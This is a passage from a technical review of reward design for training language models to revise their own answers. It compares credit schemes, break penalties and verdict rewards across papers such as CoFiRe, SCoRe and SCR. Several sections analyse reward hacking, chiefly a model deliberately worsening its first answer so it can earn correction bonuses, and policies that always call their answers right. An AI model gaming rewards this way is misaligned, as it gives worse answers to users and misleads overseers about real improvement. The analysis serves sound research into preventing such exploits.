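g₂ − (⟨g₂, g₁⟩ / ‖g₁‖²) · g₁

This removes the part of g₂ that opposes g₁ and leaves the rest.

| Training, first → final | Video-MME | MLVU | LongVideoBench |
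|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 60.4% → 60.1% | 65.9% → 65.5% | 58.3% → 57.6% |
| Outcome reward | 60.3% → 60.8% | 65.9% → 67.8% | 57.9% → 61.2% |
| CoFiRe | 64.2% → 64.5% | 69.9% → 71.2% | 62.3% → 65.2% |

Outcome reward improved the revision but not the first answer. CoFiRe scored higher than outcome reward by an average of 4.1 points on first answers and 3.7 on final ones. Its revision gain was smaller on all three benchmarks, so choosing between the two models by revision gain would have meant picking the worse one. When they retrieved new frames in a single round, the two models fixed almost the same share of their wrong first answers, 26.3% for CoFiRe and 26.6% for outcome reward. CoFiRe's advantage therefore came mainly from getting more first answers right.

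Lin and colleagues call the problem confidence erosion, but the first answers here mostly stalled, and the largest drop was 0.4 points. The discount in the formula may be too small to explain even a stall. On the 424 Video-MME questions where CoFiRe's model retrieved frames in a single round, it fixed 56 wrong answers (ρ ≈ 26%) and broke 47 right ones (δ ≈ 22%). At those rates, a final-answer reward would still credit first-answer accuracy at about half its full value (this reference's calculation). The correction bonus lowers that further, but the shared weights probably cause some of the stall.

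The step-by-step results on Video-MME point the same way. Each row adds to the one above it:

| Version | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 60.3% | 60.8% |
| Separate credit | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| Supervised loss at the answer token | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Floor, KL penalty at the answer token, and rewards for fixes and breaks | 62.0% | 62.3% |
| Gradient protection | 63.2% | 63.4% |
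| KL penalty on later tokens, and more training on questions the pretrained model missed | 64.2% | 64.5% |

Separate credit accounted for 0.7 of the 3.9 points gained on first answers. The supervised loss added 1.3 points and gradient protection added 1.2. Adding the floor alone changed first-answer accuracy by 0.1 points and lowered final accuracy by 0.2. The floor may rarely have applied, because it was set 10 points below the pretrained model and the policy began training with better first answers than that model, at least on the test sets.

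The gains from individual steps are uncertain because Lin and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Giving separate credit added 0.8 points to final accuracy, or about 22 of Video-MME's 2,700 questions. That is smaller than the 0.9-point gap between the published result of Reflect-R1, a competing method, and the lower score it got when the researchers re-ran it. The overall lead of about four points, repeated on three benchmarks, is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from one model and one kind of task.

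### Degraded first answers in practice

In the reward-hacking appendix of *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng report seeing the more serious failure in their own codebase. The model made its first answer worse so that there was always something to correct. They don't say how often this happened or which reward caused it, so their report is evidence only that the exploit can happen in ordinary training code.

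Their method, Self-Disagreement, has an obvious opening for it. It trains the policy on the same exchange that they used to test SCoRe, in which the model argues against its own answer before answering again. GRPO treats the first and final answers as one trajectory, with a single advantage for both. (The opposing argument's tokens receive no training.) The main reward terms are:

- 1 for a right first answer;
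- 1 for a right final answer, or 2 if the first answer and the opposing one were both wrong;
- 0.4 for a true verdict on whether the opposing answer is right;
- −0.5 for giving up a right answer, or for rejecting a right opposing answer and ending up wrong.

With these terms, unlike with the shared SCoRe total, a policy that can reach the right answer either way never earns more by making an error (this reference's arithmetic). A rollout that is right throughout, with a true verdict, earns 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4. One that starts wrong and accepts a right opposing answer earns 1.4. One that starts wrong, is given a wrong opposing answer and still finds the right one earns 2 + 0.4 = 2.4, the same as being right throughout.

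The choice of training questions may also have helped. Abbasloo and Cheng kept only the questions that the untrained model answered correctly in 5% to 60% of samples, which left 476 of 2,629. A policy earns the most reward from planting errors on questions it can always answer, and few of those would have remained after this filter.

The researchers checked for the exploit in three ways. When they compared versions at the same training step, first-answer accuracy didn't fall in those that trained on disagreement. By the end of training, it averaged 55.6% on Qwen3-8B, up from 53.3% before training, and 36.9% on Gemma-2 9B, up from 27.0%. But it rose in every version, including one that ran the whole exchange and rewarded only the first answer, so the researchers treat first-answer accuracy as a control, not a result.

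They also measured how often the final answer copied the opposing one, which would be another easy way to produce corrections. The rate was 69.3% in the version that rewarded only the first answer, 70.5% with the verdict reward removed, and 39.3% to 41.9% in versions that rewarded the verdict. Fewer than 2% of first or final answers had format errors, except for first answers from Gemma trained with SCoRe, at about 5%.

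Abbasloo and Cheng point out that a policy that stubbornly rejects valid objections would pass all these checks, because they test for only one kind of failure. They therefore penalize stubbornness in the reward and measure it separately. In tests with 17 different challengers, training raised the rate at which Qwen3-8B kept a right answer against a wrong challenge from 53.3% to 88.9%. But when the model was wrong and the challenger right, the share of cases in which the model ended up right fell from 84.1% to 53.3%.

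The trade was worthwhile overall. Average final accuracy across nine benchmarks, measured after the model had argued against itself, rose from 50.0% to 55.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 19.9% to 37.8% on Gemma.

First-answer accuracy can also miss planted errors. Training usually raises it, so a policy could give worse first answers on a few problems and still show an increase because it improved on most others. Those errors would matter in ordinary use, where the model answers only once.

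### Limiting what passes back to the first answer

In reinforcement learning with several steps, a discount factor γ sets how much of a later reward counts toward an earlier action. With SCoRe's rewards, the first attempt would receive

r1 + γ · [r2 + α(r2 − r1)]

With a discount factor γ and a correction bonus α, the first attempt earns a return of 1 + γ if both answers are right, and γ(1 + α) if it is wrong and the second answer corrects it. By this report's own calculation, the wrong first answer earns more whenever γα is above 1. If α is 10, that happens at any discount factor above 0.1. Kumar and colleagues set γ to 0 in all their main experiments, so the first attempt earned only its own reward, r1, and a deliberate error earned nothing.

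With γ = 0.8 and α = 1, the policy collapsed as it did in plain two-turn training. At those settings, the first attempt receives 1.8 when both answers are right and 1.6 when the second answer repairs an error, so the result isn't evidence about planted errors. It shows that passing credit back, together with a small bonus, wasn't enough to keep the policy revising.

Some methods reinforce only the text in which the model reflects on its mistake. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025), a model that fails a task writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again. If the retry succeeds, GRPO rewards only the reflection tokens. If the first attempt succeeds, there is no update. *ScRPO* (2025) collects wrong solutions in a pool, asks the model to reflect on them, and rewards only the self-correction process when the final answer is correct.

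Rewarding only the reflection removes the incentive to plant errors in the first answer, since that answer's tokens get no share of the reward. But it also provides no incentive for a correct first answer, so something else has to maintain first-answer accuracy. CoFiRe's results suggest that updates to shared weights can affect the first answer even when it gets no reward from the revision.

Setting γ to 0 gives a first attempt no credit for being useful without being right, though it can be, for instance if its working is clear enough to make the mistake easy to find. Tian, Tang and Wu (2026), in *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, therefore pass the final result back to the first attempt. Their model, Qwen3-VL-8B, looks at a picture and writes a program to reproduce it in TikZ, a language for drawing figures. The program is run, and the model sees the drawing, or a short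 error status if the program failed, and writes a revised version. Each program gets a score for how closely its drawing matches the target, or 0 if it produces no drawing.

Write S₀ for the first program's score and S₁ for the revision's. The first program's immediate reward is S₀ and the revision's is S₁ − S₀. With no discounting, each program is credited with its own reward plus whatever follows:

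credit for the first program: S₀ + (S₁ − S₀) = S₁

credit for the revision: S₁ − S₀

The S₀ terms cancel, so a deliberately bad first program earns no more than a good one if both lead to the same final drawing. Tian and colleagues note that crediting the first program with S₁ − S₀ alone would have favoured a lower first score. The first-score terms don't cancel in SCoRe, because it multiplies the improvement by 10 and also rewards the final answer.

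The researchers compared four combinations of credit. The figures are for step 75, on 150 test pictures:

| First program's credit | Revision's credit | First programs that ran | Average change in score from revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score, S₁ | Improvement, S₁ − S₀ | 91.3% | +0.012 |
| Own score, S₀ | Improvement, S₁ − S₀ | 88.0% | −0.001 |
| Final score, S₁ | Final score, S₁ | training failed from step 26 | – |
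| Own score, S₀ | Final score, S₁ | training failed from step 26 | – |

The changes in score count only pictures for which both programs ran. Passing the final score back looks better than fully separate credit, but the evidence is weak. The two versions differ by five pictures out of 150 in how many programs ran. At step 50, the version with separate credit had slightly better first programs, and at step 100, revising slightly lowered the score on average in the version that passes the final score back.

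When the revision's credit was the final score, S₁, revisions grew longer until most no longer ran, and in one version 86% reached the length limit. Subtracting the first program's score, S₀, leaves the average update unchanged but affects the noise, like the −αr1 term in SCoRe's bonus. Without the subtraction, a poor revision of a good program can get more credit than a good revision of a poor one. Tian and colleagues recalculated the credit for 8,000 rollouts and found that using S₁ in place of S₁ − S₀ reversed the sign of the revision's advantage in 37.2% of them. This supports the idea that a correction bonus helps partly by reducing noise. Training also ignored outputs that hit the length limit and so never directly discouraged them, which may have contributed to the length problem.

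On another 945 pictures, the preferred version's first programs ran 92.7% of the time and its revised programs 92.8%. A model that continued ordinary single-program training from the same starting point for the same 100 iterations reached 88.3%. However, the two-program method made 16 weight updates per iteration while ordinary training made one, so the better first programs may be partly due to the extra updates.

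First programs improved here even though they were rewarded by the final score, the arrangement that Lin and colleagues blame for stalled first answers. This may be because the revisions did so little. At the start of training, revising rescued 1 of 27 failed programs and broke none of the 123 that ran. Counting only whether a program ran, the rescue and breakage rates (ρ + δ) added up to about 4%, so using the final result kept about 96% of the reward difference between a working first program and a failed one (this reference's calculation). That difference shrinks little while revisions rarely change the outcome, and more as the model gets better at repairing its mistakes.

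## A penalty for changing a right answer

Some reward designs combine the correction bonus with a penalty for changing a right answer, and a few make the penalty larger than the bonus. A large penalty makes the policy less likely to revise its answers, even in some cases where a revision would have raised accuracy.

### How sure the model has to be

Suppose a model believes its first answer is right with probability p. If it revises, it fixes a wrong answer with chance ρ and breaks a right one with chance δ. Count a fix as +1 and a break as −β, where β is the size of the break penalty relative to the correction bonus. Leaving the answer alone earns 0. The expected reward for revising is

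(1 − p)ρ − βpδ

This is positive when

p < ρ / (ρ + βδ)

At β = 1, the threshold is the break-even point a* applied to a single answer instead of a whole set of problems. A larger β lowers it. With ρ = δ = 0.3 (the calculations in this part are this reference's own):

| β | Threshold | Revise if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.30) | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.45) | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.60) | 0.33 |

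Correcting a wrong answer and making a right answer wrong change accuracy by the same amount, so β = 1 gives the highest expected accuracy if the model's estimates are sound. At β = 2, a model that is 40% sure of its answer keeps it, even though revising would raise its chance of being right to 46%.

There are still reasons to choose a larger β. A model asked to look for a mistake may doubt a right answer too readily, as Gemini seems to have done on MATH. Training problems may also be harder than the ones people will ask, so the model would have more right answers it could spoil in use than in training. And changing a right answer to a wrong one can do more harm than failing to correct a wrong one if a user has already relied on the right answer.

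The size of β matters only because the model is unsure which answers are right. A policy that could always tell would keep its right answers and try to fix its wrong ones at any positive β. Real models are far from this. In CoFiRe, the video method of Lin and colleagues, the model's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.68, meaning that a right first answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

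Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, provides rates for trying out the formula. Lee had four small open-weight models answer multiple-choice questions, then told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With up to 1,024 tokens to reply, Qwen3-4B fixed 43.2% of its wrong answers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and broke 13.6% of its right ones. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points from 66.0%. A reward with a break penalty would have scored the same behaviour like this:

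| β | Break-even accuracy | Average reward per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | +5.7 |
| 1.5 | 68% | +1.2 |
| 2 | 61% | −3.3 |

At β = 2, training would discourage a behavior that raises accuracy by almost six points, unless the model could learn which answers are worth revising.

### What published rewards charge

Four methods have reward values published in enough detail to compare. In SCR, from *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Han, Di and colleagues, 2026), the model solves a mathematics problem, judges its solution and revises it only if the verdict is "wrong". *M3-AD* (2026) trains models to spot defects in photographs of industrial products and to reflect on their first judgement when it seems unreliable. The third method is CoFiRe. In the fourth, from *Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models* (Parab, 2026), the model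 generates questions about what would follow if a step in its solution were wrong, then writes alternative solutions.

| Method | Fix | Break | Right answer kept after revising | Wrong answer kept after revising | No revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0 |
| M3-AD | +1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| CoFiRe | +1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0, or −0.2 for a different wrong answer | – |
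| Counterfactual Self-Questioning | +0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The last two methods always produce a second answer during training, so "no revision" doesn't arise.

Every method except CoFiRe also rewards the revision for a right final answer, and a break loses that reward too. The next table adds 1 for a right final answer where it applies and gives the effective β, as calculated for this reference. The M3-AD value relies on the assumption that the final-answer and reflection rewards have equal weight, and it leaves out the extra points for naming and locating a defect.

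| Method | Gain from fixing instead of staying wrong | Loss from breaking instead of staying right | Effective β | Change the answer if p is below (ρ = δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| M3-AD | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| CoFiRe | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| Counterfactual Self-Questioning | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

Only CoFiRe penalizes changing a right answer to a wrong one more than it rewards correcting a wrong answer. SCR and M3-AD subtract 0.5 when the model starts revising a right answer, whether or not the revision makes it wrong. This discourages the model from starting a revision, but once it has started, making the answer wrong adds relatively little to the penalty.

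In SCR, starting to revise a wrong answer earns 0.9 with probability ρ and −0.3 otherwise, an average of 1.2ρ − 0.3. Starting to revise a right answer lowers the average reward by 0.5 + δ compared with leaving it alone. With ρ = δ = 0.3, the average changes are +0.06 and −0.80, so revising raises the expected reward only if p, the probability that the answer is right, is below about 7%. If the model fixes fewer than a quarter of its wrong answers, revising lowers the expected reward even when the model is certain that its answer is wrong. The corresponding threshold for M3-AD is about 21%.

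In SCR, a policy can't raise its reward by planting errors and then fixing them, because a fix earns 0.9 in total and an unrevised right answer earns 1. However, the minus sign on the fix term may be a misprint, because Han and colleagues describe the term as rewarding successful corrections. If the term were +0.1, a fix would earn 1.1, and planting errors would raise the reward.

Under M3-AD's reward, a model can gain by planting an error in its first answer and then fixing it. The fix earns the reflection bonus on top of the reward for a right final answer, while being right from the start earns only the latter. A planted error is easy to fix because there are only two possible answers to whether a product has a defect. *M3-AD* reports higher accuracy after reflection than before it, but planted errors would produce the same pattern.

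The evidence that M3-AD's reflection reward helps is mixed. These are accuracies for its 4-billion-parameter model, with the consistency reward checking that the output is well formed and agrees with itself:

| Other rewards in training | Without reflection reward | With reflection reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 76.0% |
| Accuracy | 77.7% | 74.3% |
| Consistency | 77.9% | 75.6% |
| Accuracy and consistency | 76.1% | 80.3% |

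The full combination performed best, but adding the reflection reward to either of the other two rewards alone lowered accuracy. A separate comparison supports penalizing useless reflection. Versions that gave a penalty of 1 for changing a right answer but scored useless reflection at +0.5 or 0 still led to redundant reflection, and a penalty of 0.5 for useless reflection reduced it.

Parab's method has no explicit penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one, although the model still loses the reward for a right answer when it does so. Gains on GSM8K ranged from 0.2 to 2.7 points and were largest for the smallest models. The abstract reports gains of 6.7 to 12.4 points, which don't appear in the detailed results. Parab doesn't separate wrong answers that were corrected from right answers that were made wrong, so we can't tell from the experiments whether a penalty would have helped.

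### Structured Reasoning in detail

In a pilot study of how reasoning models use their output, Han and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the steps in solutions to MATH problems. The solutions came from three small versions of DeepSeek-R1 and from Qwen3-32B. Checking and revising were far more frequent than planning, deduction or looking at the problem in a new way. But over 90% of revisions either confirmed a right answer or left a wrong one wrong.

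These models solve most MATH problems, so many of their answers were already right, and keeping them was the correct result. The 90% figure is therefore not a failure rate, but the pilot does suggest that much of the checking was unnecessary.

SCR makes each part of the process visible so that training can reward it separately. The model writes an answer, then a critique that ends in T for right or F for wrong. After T it stops, and after F it must write a revised answer. Training has three steps:

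- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model imitates about 7,000 examples in this format, with critiques and corrections from teacher models. An end marker follows each critique that confirms a right answer, so the model learns to stop there. Training ignores the tokens of wrong first answers, to avoid teaching the mistakes.
- **Stage I of reinforcement learning.** The model earns 1 for a right first answer, 1 for a true verdict and 0.1 for correct format. Only the answer and critique tokens receive updates.
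- **Stage II.** The model earns 1 for a right final answer, plus the revision charges in the table above and a format reward. Every token receives updates, including those of the first answer.

Stage I raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts on mathematics from 56% to 87%, but the share of right answers that it recognised as right fell from 93% to 76%. The model therefore judged about a quarter of its right answers to be wrong, and the format required it to revise them. This is a good reason to penalise revisions of right answers in Stage II.

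However, the penalties also give the model an incentive to call a wrong answer right. Stage II has no reward for the verdict, so a model that calls its wrong answer right earns 0, while one that tries to revise it and fails earns −0.3. Han and colleagues report verdict accuracy after Stage I but not after Stage II, so it isn't clear whether the model learned to misjudge its wrong answers.

Accuracy, averaged over eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, was as follows:

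| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6% | 34.1% | 24.7% |
| GRPO alone | 46.6% | 39.0% | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuning on long solutions, then GRPO | 46.7% | 39.0% | 33.4% |
| SCR, fine-tuning only | 39.2% | 26.5% | 29.2% |
| SCR, after Stage I | 43.9% | 34.7% | 33.5% |
| SCR, after Stage II | 48.0% | 39.8% | 34.3% |

SCR beat the best alternative by 0.7 to 1.3 points. Most of its improvement on the two Qwen models came in Stage II, which added more training, rewarded the final answer for the first time and introduced the revision penalties. Han and colleagues didn't run Stage II without the penalties, so it is unknown how much the penalties contributed.

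The clearer benefit is shorter output. On Qwen2.5-3B, SCR reduced average length by up to 50%, with the largest reduction on MATH, probably because the model stops as soon as it judges its answer right. It begins learning to do this during fine-tuning, so the revision penalties may contribute little to the reduction.

### When the penalty is too large

Han and colleagues also doubled the weight of the revision penalties on Qwen2.5-3B. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell from 31.0% to 29.9%. With the doubled penalties, revising an answer that is certainly wrong raises the expected reward only if the model can fix more than 43% of such answers (this reference's calculation). Doubling the weight of the final-answer reward instead lowered accuracy about as much, to 29.7%, so the test doesn't show that the penalties in particular are the problem.

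CoFiRe provides a more direct test of the break penalty. Lin and colleagues chose its size by looking at how the supervised model revised before reinforcement learning. They calculated the β at which its average reward for revising would be zero:

β = (fixes − 0.2 × switches between wrong answers) / breaks ≈ 1.43

They then set β slightly higher, at 1.5. This makes the net reward for revising as often as before slightly negative, so the policy has to revise more selectively for revisions to increase its reward.

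Raising β to 2.0 cut by a third the share of questions on which the model looked for new video frames, and final accuracy fell. Even larger penalties almost eliminated the search and lowered accuracy further. The formula helps explain the strong response. The supervised model's revisions lose an average of 0.07 per break at β = 1.5 and 0.57 at β = 2.0, about eight times as much (this reference's calculation). A model that can't tell which revisions will succeed can avoid most of that loss by revising less.

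Even the default penalty may be too high for the trained model. On Video-MME, its single-round searches corrected 56 wrong answers and made 47 right ones wrong, a net gain of nine. With β = 1.5, the same revisions score 56 − 70.5 = −14.5, before any penalty for switching between wrong answers. The total reward is therefore negative even though accuracy improved. However, Lin and colleagues did not test β = 1 in this comparison.

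A penalty also can't prevent a model from changing a right answer when the new evidence looks decisive. In one of CoFiRe's failures, the question asked how far a traveller had gone. The model worked out the right answer, 3,224 miles, from a route map. It then searched for a figure on screen and found "254,000 MILES", the length of the American rail network in 1916. The number matched another answer option exactly, so the model switched. It had read the graphic correctly but hadn't checked whether the number answered the question.

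### Resisting pressure without becoming stubborn

Similar trade-offs arise when someone disagrees with the model. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four open-weight models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then showed them the answers of six simulated peers, without explanations. When the peers were divided, the models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9%. When all six gave the right answer, the share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose by less, from 32.7% to 51.5%.

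This could support a larger break penalty for models that work in groups, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. The questions a model first got wrong are probably harder, and a bare answer from a peer may not help the model much in solving them.

Qu and colleagues then asked the models to reconsider before settling on a final answer. The figures below are for unanimous peers, averaged over versions with and without a peer labelled as an authority:

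| | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned, all peers wrong | 63.9% | 41.2% |
| Wrong answers corrected, all peers right | 52.7% | 33.4% |

Reflection reduced both ρ and δ by just over a third. It mostly made the models return to their first answer, whether or not it was right. If ρ and δ fall in the same proportion, the break-even point ρ/(ρ + δ) doesn't change, so revision helps or hurts in the same cases as before, but by less.

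Reflection here was only a prompt, but directly altering a model's internal activity had a similar effect. Lee compared Qwen3-4B's activations when it kept a right answer with those when it gave one up, then added the difference to its activations while it responded to a challenge. The strongest version reduced abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy didn't change.

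Lee then applied the change only where a classifier predicted that the first answer was right. This gained at most 0.4 points for Qwen3-4B. Using the answer key instead of the classifier gained 6.9 points, so most of the possible benefit depended on knowing which first answers were right.

Giving the model more room to reason was a better way to separate fixes from breaks. When Lee raised the limit on Qwen3-4B's reply from 96 to 1,024 tokens, the fix rate on MMLU rose from 12.3% to 43.2%, while the break rate rose only from 8.4% to 13.6%. Lee's steering experiments on this model may exaggerate how tightly fixes and breaks are linked, because the model answered without any reasoning.

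Training can teach a model to keep right answers, but the choice of examples matters. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) rewards a right final answer and the progress made at each reasoning step. In its setup for challenges to the model's own answer, the first answer is always right. On those examples alone, a policy could earn the full final-answer reward by never changing its first answer.

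Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained a model both to resist wrong claims and to accept right ones. They had two smaller models debate trivia questions and built a tree of possible replies. Each reply scored a point if it gave the right answer, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. They then trained the model to prefer higher-scoring replies, balancing examples of the two behaviors. This is preference training, which compares pairs of replies, rather than reinforcement learning with an explicit reward.

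They compared it with training on only one kind of example, using Llama 3.1 70B:

| Training | Accuracy before "Are you sure?" | Accuracy after | Persuaded of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 40.1% | 60.8% |
| Accepting only | 65.2% | 55.7% | 85.8% |
| Resisting only | 43.9% | 43.5% | 15.1% |
| Both | 73.2% | 73.4% | 22.7% |

After training only to resist, the model lost almost no accuracy when challenged, but its first answers were much worse. Their accuracy also varied widely between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With balanced training, the model kept its first-answer accuracy and no longer lost accuracy when challenged.

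A model that never revises would also leave the total unchanged, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ran a further test in which half the dialogues required the model to keep a right answer and half required it to accept a correction. Balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%. The trained models tended to switch when they found the other answer more plausible than their own, and how confident the other speaker sounded mattered less.

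A reinforcement-learning reward can make a similar distinction between pressure and evidence. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) gave a model a question with a passage supporting one position, then with a passage supporting the opposite, and recorded its response to each without pressure. In GRPO training, a supposed authority always asserted the first position, and the model earned more reward for staying close to its unpressured response to whichever passage it had read. Repeating one position regardless of the evidence therefore earned less. Other reward terms penalized hedging and agreement with the authority's opinion.

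On factual questions, Mistral-7B's responses changed less as pressure increased, with the average contradiction score falling from 0.049 to 0.032. Its responses to opposing passages became more distinct, with the score rising from 0.29 to 0.38. The reward and these measures both rely on a language model that scores whether two texts contradict each other, so they could share its errors. The method also uses the model's response without pressure as the standard, even when that response is wrong. It trains the model to change its position when the evidence changes, but does not train it to respond to objections that correctly identify a mistake in its original answer.

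## Rewarding a true verdict on one's own answer

A verdict reward gives a model credit for correctly judging whether its own answer is right. A model that can do this can revise its wrong answers and leave the right ones alone, which a break penalty alone can't teach. In Lee's steering experiment, most of the possible gain depended on knowing which first answers were right.

### What a perfect verdict is worth

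One experiment in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* replaces the model's own verdict with one that is always correct. Five models answered 709 four-choice questions about mathematical reasoning. The researchers told each model whether its answer was right, without revealing the correct option, and let it answer again.

This one bit of information almost eliminated breaks. The models kept 97% to 99.9% of their right answers, which is unsurprising because they had been told those answers were right. The fix rate varied much more. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large fixed about 17% of their wrong answers, GPT-4o 33%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and DeepSeek-R1 41%. Guessing among the three remaining options would have fixed 33%, so Llama and Mistral did worse than chance.

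If revision breaks no correct answers, the gain is (1 − a)ρ. This limit is 19.9% × 33.4%, or 6.6 points, for GPT-4o. Mistral Large had more mistakes to fix but repaired a smaller share of them, so its limit is only 4.3 points (both limits are this report's calculations). A verdict reward can therefore help only as far as the model can repair the mistakes it finds.

The models could also sometimes detect mistakes without help. On these questions they revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but their accuracy hardly changed.

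### How the reward works, and the constant verdict

The reward takes four steps:

1. The policy answers a problem.
2. The answer key labels the answer right or wrong, and the policy doesn't see the label.
3. The policy receives the problem and its own answer, and writes a verdict of "right" or "wrong", usually after some reasoning.
4. The verdict earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

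Write t for the share of right answers that the policy calls right, and w for the share of wrong answers that it calls wrong. With first-answer accuracy a,

average verdict reward = a·t + (1 − a)·w

A policy that always outputs the verdict "right" has t = 1 and w = 0, so its average reward is a. If 90% of its answers are right, it averages 0.9 without checking any of them.

A policy that recognises 85% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones earns only 0.85 (the calculations in this part are this reference's own). It would earn more by ignoring what it notices. When an answer looks wrong to this policy, the chance that it really is wrong is

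0.1 × 0.85 / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.15) ≈ 39%

The verdict "right" still has the higher expected reward, so this policy does best by always giving it. Once every verdict is the same, GRPO has no better and worse verdicts to compare, and training can't easily recover.

Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2026) introduce ADPO in *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization*. The method trains models that read images to write an answer followed by a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the answer is to be right. The researchers first tried rewarding any score on the correct side of a threshold, but within 17 training steps nearly every answer had a score of 1, whether it was right or wrong.

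The usual remedy is to balance the examples. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fill each verification batch with equal numbers of right and wrong answers from the current policy. They discard malformed and very long solutions and problems that the policy never solves, and draw the remaining solutions from many different problems. In a balanced batch, a policy that always gives the same verdict earns an average reward of 0.5, while one that correctly judges 85% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones still earns 0.85.

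Balancing right and wrong answers in training leads to many mistaken "wrong" verdicts when most answers are right in actual use. If 90% are right, the same policy will call 22% of its answers wrong, and 61% of those will be right. Balanced training teaches the policy to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it also fits the policy's verdicts to an even split between them. A system that revises after every "wrong" verdict may therefore need a stricter threshold for that verdict.

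ADPO uses a ranking reward instead. It compares each answer's score with the scores of answers in the same group that have the opposite label. The reward is the share of these comparisons in which the right answer has the higher score. Suppose seven of eight answers are right. If all eight have the same score, every comparison is a tie and each answer gets a reward of 0. If the wrong answer has the lowest score, each gets a reward of 1. Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong produce no update.

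Compared with the threshold reward, the ranking reward raised the AUC (the chance that a right answer scores above a wrong one) by 1.3 points on mathematics and 11.8 on operating phone apps. It suits a system that samples several answers and picks one. A system with a single answer must also decide how low a score justifies revising, and a model rewarded only for ordering answers doesn't learn that.

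### Solving and verifying in one batch

In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) train a policy to solve problems and verify its own solutions in the same update. In their method, RISE, the policy writes eight solutions to each problem, and a program scores each one 1 for a right answer in the required box, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the box and −1 for an answer outside it. The policy then has to predict the scores of some of these solutions, and the program grades its predictions on the same scale. The default batch sizes are 1,024 for training and 128 for verification.

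Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 8,523 of the harder MATH problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The 1.5B model correctly predicted the score of its own answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 26.8% for the same model trained only to solve problems.

This difference probably overstates the improvement in judgement. A score of 26.8% is worse than a coin flip, which suggests that the solving-only model often failed to give a valid score. The largest improvements also came on the hardest benchmarks, such as AIME 2024, where a small model gets most problems wrong and could do well by always predicting failure. The 7B model solved 42.9% of problems on average, so always predicting failure would be correct about 57% of the time (this reference's estimate). The trained models all scored above 69%, so they learned more than to always predict failure.

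The practical benefit was small. With four answers per problem, RISE beat ordinary majority voting by 0.2 points on the 3B model and 1.9 on the 7B.

### Paying for each step or only for the outcome

In S2R and SPOC, the policy writes a solution and a verdict on it within the same rollout. It stops if the verdict is "right" and tries again if it is "wrong".

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R*, first fine-tune the policy on 3,100 to 4,600 examples of this pattern. They noticed that existing models tend to verify an answer by solving the problem again. Asked for a number such that 27 plus twice the number is 39, a model derives 6 a second time and compares the two answers. They trained their models to substitute the answer into the problem instead, checking that 27 + 2 × 6 = 39. Substitution can expose a mistake that a second derivation would repeat.

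They then compared two rewards. The outcome reward gives the whole rollout +1 if the last solution is right and −1 if it is wrong. The step reward gives +1 to each right solution and true verdict, and −1 to each wrong solution and false verdict. Each step's baseline is the average reward of steps with the same history, such as those that follow one wrong solution and one true verdict.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This reference calculated the second row from the published accuracy, recall and precision:

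| Measure | Fine-tuning only | Step reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy | 61.6% | 74.6% | 66.5% |
| Right answers called right | 60% | 77% | 65% |
| Wrong answers called wrong | 66.8% | 64.8% | 70.1% |
| Wrong answers fixed | 6.5% | 12.2% | 13.6% |
| Right answers broken | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Average accuracy on seven tests | 59.3% | 62.0% | 62.4% |

The step reward raised verdict accuracy by 13 points, but all the improvement came from recognising right answers, and the policy caught slightly fewer of its mistakes than before. About 80% of the answers it judged were right, so most of the available verdict reward was for recognising those. Always saying "right" would have scored about 81%, more than the trained policy did.

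The outcome reward gave no credit for verdicts, but training with it still led the policy to catch more mistakes. Missing a mistake ends the rollout with a wrong answer, while a false alarm usually only leads to another attempt. Rewarding true verdicts improved the verdicts here but not the answers. Final accuracy was about the same under both rewards on the two Qwen models, and on Llama 3.1 8B it was 40.3% with the outcome reward and 38.2% with the reward for true verdicts.

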